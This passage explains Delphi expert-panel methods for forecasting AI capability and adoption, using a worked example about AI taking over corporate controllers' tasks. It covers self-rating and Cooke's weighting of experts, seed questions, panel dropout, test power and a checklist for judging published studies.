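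Brockhoff's own experiment is closer to a real panel because the participants had worked in banking. In groups of 4 to 11, they answered factual and forecasting questions about finance, such as the price of a share six months earlier and six months later. They rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5. The people who rated themselves highest did not reliably make the smallest errors on either type of question. The ratings were related to how many years people had spent in banking and which fields they had worked in, so they seem to have rated their careers more than their knowledge of the figure in question. A professor with thirty years in computer science could easily rate their expertise on AI agents in the same way.

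Other studies disagree about self-ratings. Rowe and Wright list two in which they had some validity and four, including Brockhoff's, in which they had no relationship with objective expertise. In one of those four, by Larréché and Moinpour, selecting people by an external measure of expertise improved accuracy, but selecting them by confidence did not. Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights. A weighted average would also treat a panellist who chooses 4 as knowing twice as much as one who chooses 2, which is not necessarily true.

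Self-ratings are more useful for comparing questions than for comparing people. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) had 151 students in eight groups forecast events up to about six months ahead. They later found the answers to 32 of the 40 questions. The higher a group's self-rating on a question, the smaller its error tended to be, with a correlation of −0.60, compared with −0.46 for almanac questions. If technical experts typically rate themselves 4 on matching invoices and 2 on explaining departures from a budget, readers have some reason to trust the median for invoices more.

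The best use of self-ratings is to publish them next to each group's median while giving everyone in the group the same weight. The researcher can also recalculate the median without people who rated themselves 1 or 2, and report both medians if they differ much.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), bases the weights on a test. Each expert answers a set of seed questions, usually ten or more. For each question, the expert gives a low number, a median and a high number, with a 5 per cent chance that the true answer is below the low number and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one. The researcher then scores these answers for calibration and informativeness.

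Calibration measures how well the true answers match the expert's stated probabilities. In the long run, 5 per cent of the answers should fall below the expert's low number, 45 per cent between the low number and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the high number, and 5 per cent above the high number. For *N* questions, the mismatch is 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* is the observed share in each of the four intervals and *p* is the expected share. The researcher compares this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. A score near 1 indicates good calibration, and a score near 0 means that chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

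Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. An expert who always answers "between 0 and 100 per cent" is rarely wrong but adds no information. Each expert's weight is their calibration multiplied by their informativeness, and anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff gets a weight of zero. The researcher usually picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

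In an invented example, two engineers answer ten seed questions:

| | Engineer with wide ranges | Engineer with narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals, from lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Calibration × informativeness | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Share of the weight | 77% | 23% |

The engineer with narrow ranges is twice as informative but receives less than a quarter of the weight, because four of the ten true answers fell outside the engineer's ranges when only one should have. This is typical, since calibration scores usually differ between experts by much larger factors than informativeness scores do.

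Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they scored the forecasts on the same seed questions used to set the weights, the weighted forecasts scored higher than the equal-weight ones in 32 studies. Reusing the questions favours weighting, so they also set the weights on 80 per cent of the seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts then scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because their ranges were narrower, which made them about twice as informative as the equal-weight forecasts, though somewhat less well calibrated. Robert Clemen had earlier checked 14 studies and found no clear advantage for weighting.

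The evidence for weighting experts by their accuracy on seed questions is better than the evidence for weighting them by self-ratings. But the tests used questions whose answers were already available, so they can't show that someone who is accurate about AI over two months will also be accurate about 2030. Using one set of weights for the whole questionnaire would also be a mistake, because knowing benchmark scores doesn't justify giving an engineer more influence over the adoption forecast. A study that asks about both technical performance and adoption needs a separate set of seed questions for each.

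### Seed questions about AI

For the controller study, a seed question on capability could be: "We will give a named AI system 200 supplier invoices from a company's closed accounts. How many will it book to the same account as the company's controller did?" The researcher runs the test after collecting the answers, so nobody can look up the result. A seed question on adoption could be: "What percentage of EU companies with at least 250 employees will Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, report as using AI in its next annual survey?"

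Both questions go out of date quickly. If a new version of the system books almost every invoice correctly, everyone will give the same answer, and the question will no longer separate people who know from people who guess. The Eurostat question is useless once the figure is published, because anyone can look it up. It will also become too easy once nearly all large companies use some AI. The figure measures only whether a company uses AI, so a firm with a few chatbot licences counts the same as one that has handed its accounting over to AI. The researcher should write new seed questions for each study and collect all the answers within a few days.

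If there are ten seed questions with three numbers each, a panellist has to give thirty numbers before reaching the real questionnaire, and few controllers or engineers will do this unpaid. With a dozen people per background, it is more realistic to ask two or three seed questions, use the answers to find people who have misunderstood the task, and weight everyone in a group equally.

### The controller question over two rounds

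Suppose 12 technical and 12 business experts take part in the controller study. The capability question still asks for the chance that by the end of 2030 AI systems will be able to do half of the work on a list of controllers' tasks. The adoption question now includes an arrival date, asking for the chance that large firms will have handed over this work by the end of 2030 if such systems go on sale in 2028. Everyone may answer both questions. The researcher has announced that the forecast will combine the technical experts' median for capability with the business experts' median for adoption. The table shows the medians, with the number of answers in brackets. All the numbers are invented.

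| Question | Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Technical experts | 80% (12) | 70% (12) |
| Capability | Business experts | 30% (8) | 55% (6) |
| Adoption, given capability | Technical experts | 90% (10) | 70% (10) |
| Adoption, given capability | Business experts | 40% (12) | 50% (9) |

In the first round, four business experts answer "don't know" on capability, and two technical experts give the same answer on adoption. The forecast is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, the same as in the first calculation.

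The feedback shows both groups' medians and arguments. On capability, business experts write that controllers spend about a third of their time getting department heads to explain odd figures, often by phone, and that the task list omits this work. Technical experts write that systems already match invoices well and fail mainly when no document explains a payment. On adoption, business experts write that auditors are cautious and that firms replace accounting software once a decade. Technical experts reply that the new systems will record the evidence for each entry, so auditors can check a sample. The researcher adds the phone calls to the task list and sends the revised list with the second questionnaire.

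Seven technical experts now lower their capability answers, and most of them cite the phone calls. Researchers hope for this kind of revision, because the experts have learned something about the job that they had no reason to know. Four business experts raise their answers. Two of them cite the missing documents, and the other two write only that the engineers must know. On adoption, eight technical experts lower their answers, mainly because of the auditors. Two business experts raise theirs by ten points because they think auditors would accept the evidence records.

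Three business experts do not return the second questionnaire, which arrived while they were closing the year's accounts. The final report could read:

> The technical experts gave a median chance of 70 per cent (12 answers) that AI systems will be able to do half of controllers' work by the end of 2030, down from 80 per cent in the first round. The business experts gave a median chance of 50 per cent (9 answers) that large firms will have handed over this work by the end of 2030 if such systems go on sale in 2028, up from 40 per cent in the first round (12 answers). The combined forecast is 35 per cent. Three business experts with low adoption estimates left after the first round, and keeping their original answers would reduce the forecast to 32 per cent. Technical experts expected more adoption than business experts in both rounds.

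The overall forecast has hardly changed since the first round, but the panel has become less confident about the technology and more confident about the firms. Readers who saw only the overall figures, 32 and 35 per cent, would miss both changes.

Combining the two groups' answers would have been even more misleading. The median of all 20 first-round capability answers is 67.5 per cent, which is higher than every business expert's answer and lower than those of ten of the 12 technical experts. In the second round, the median is 62.5 per cent and the interquartile range has shrunk from 50 points to 10. The panel has therefore reached consensus by the 25-point standard of Beiderbeck and colleagues, but this is partly because some business experts deferred to the engineers and the two experts who gave the lowest answers left the panel.

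### Dropout and small groups

Dropout also explains part of the apparent change of mind on adoption. In the first round the business experts answered 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, with a median of 40. The three who left had given the three lowest answers, and the median first-round answer of the other nine was 45. Half of the rise from 40 to 50 therefore came from their leaving. To separate dropout from changes of mind, the researcher should compare the rounds using only the people who answered both.

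As Rowe and Wright point out, losing panellists could improve accuracy if the worst ones leave, but those who leave may just be the busiest or most impatient. In a study of AI, business experts may well leave sooner than technical experts, because technical experts find the subject more interesting and may have an employer that cares about the result. If the business experts who leave are mostly sceptics, the two groups will seem to converge. The researcher should avoid sending questionnaires to finance departments at the end of the year, and should report how many people of each background left and what they had answered.

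Even when nobody leaves the panel, growing agreement among its members is weak evidence of accuracy. Dalkey and Brown collected forecasts from students. In the groups that gave single estimates, errors fell by only about 4 per cent between rounds, while the spread of answers shrank much more. The ratio of error to spread rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8.

Researchers sometimes use a Mann–Whitney test to check whether two groups differ. The test ranks all the answers together and measures whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. With 12 people in each group, it has little power, meaning it will often miss a real difference. Suppose the answers within each group roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about the same as that of the business experts' first-round adoption answers. If the groups really differ by 10 points,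 the test will give a significant result at the 5 per cent level only about one time in five. If they differ by 20 points, it will do so about three times in five. Detecting the 10-point difference four times in five would take about 67 people per group.

In a panel of ordinary size, engineers and managers may disagree even when a test finds no significant difference between them. The test also assumes independent answers, so it is suitable only for the first round, before panellists have seen each other's views. With a dozen people per group, a plot showing every answer as a dot on a scale, coloured by background, is more informative.

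### A checklist for published studies

The questions below apply to any published Delphi study of AI. The most important is whether the panelists knew enough about the subjects they were asked about, because good reporting cannot make up for guesses.

1. What rule did the organisers use to select panellists, and did they set it before sending invitations? "Leading experts in AI" is not a rule that anyone else could apply.
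2. How many people of each background did the organisers invite, and how many answered each round? If one group shrank faster, look for a comparison that uses only the people who stayed.
3. Can you find each group's results, including those from the first round? If there is only a common median, check which background was in the majority.
4. How many panellists answered "don't know" or skipped the question, and what did the organisers do with "never"? If everybody answered everything, find out whether they had a choice.
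5. Did the organisers weight the answers? If the weights came from self-ratings, look for the unweighted result.
6. Do the panellists' reasons explain why the answers changed between rounds, or did people just move towards the median?
7. Is the main result about capability, adoption or both, and how many panellists had knowledge that bears on it? For a result about adoption from a panel of engineers, or about capability from a panel of managers, the number may be close to zero.
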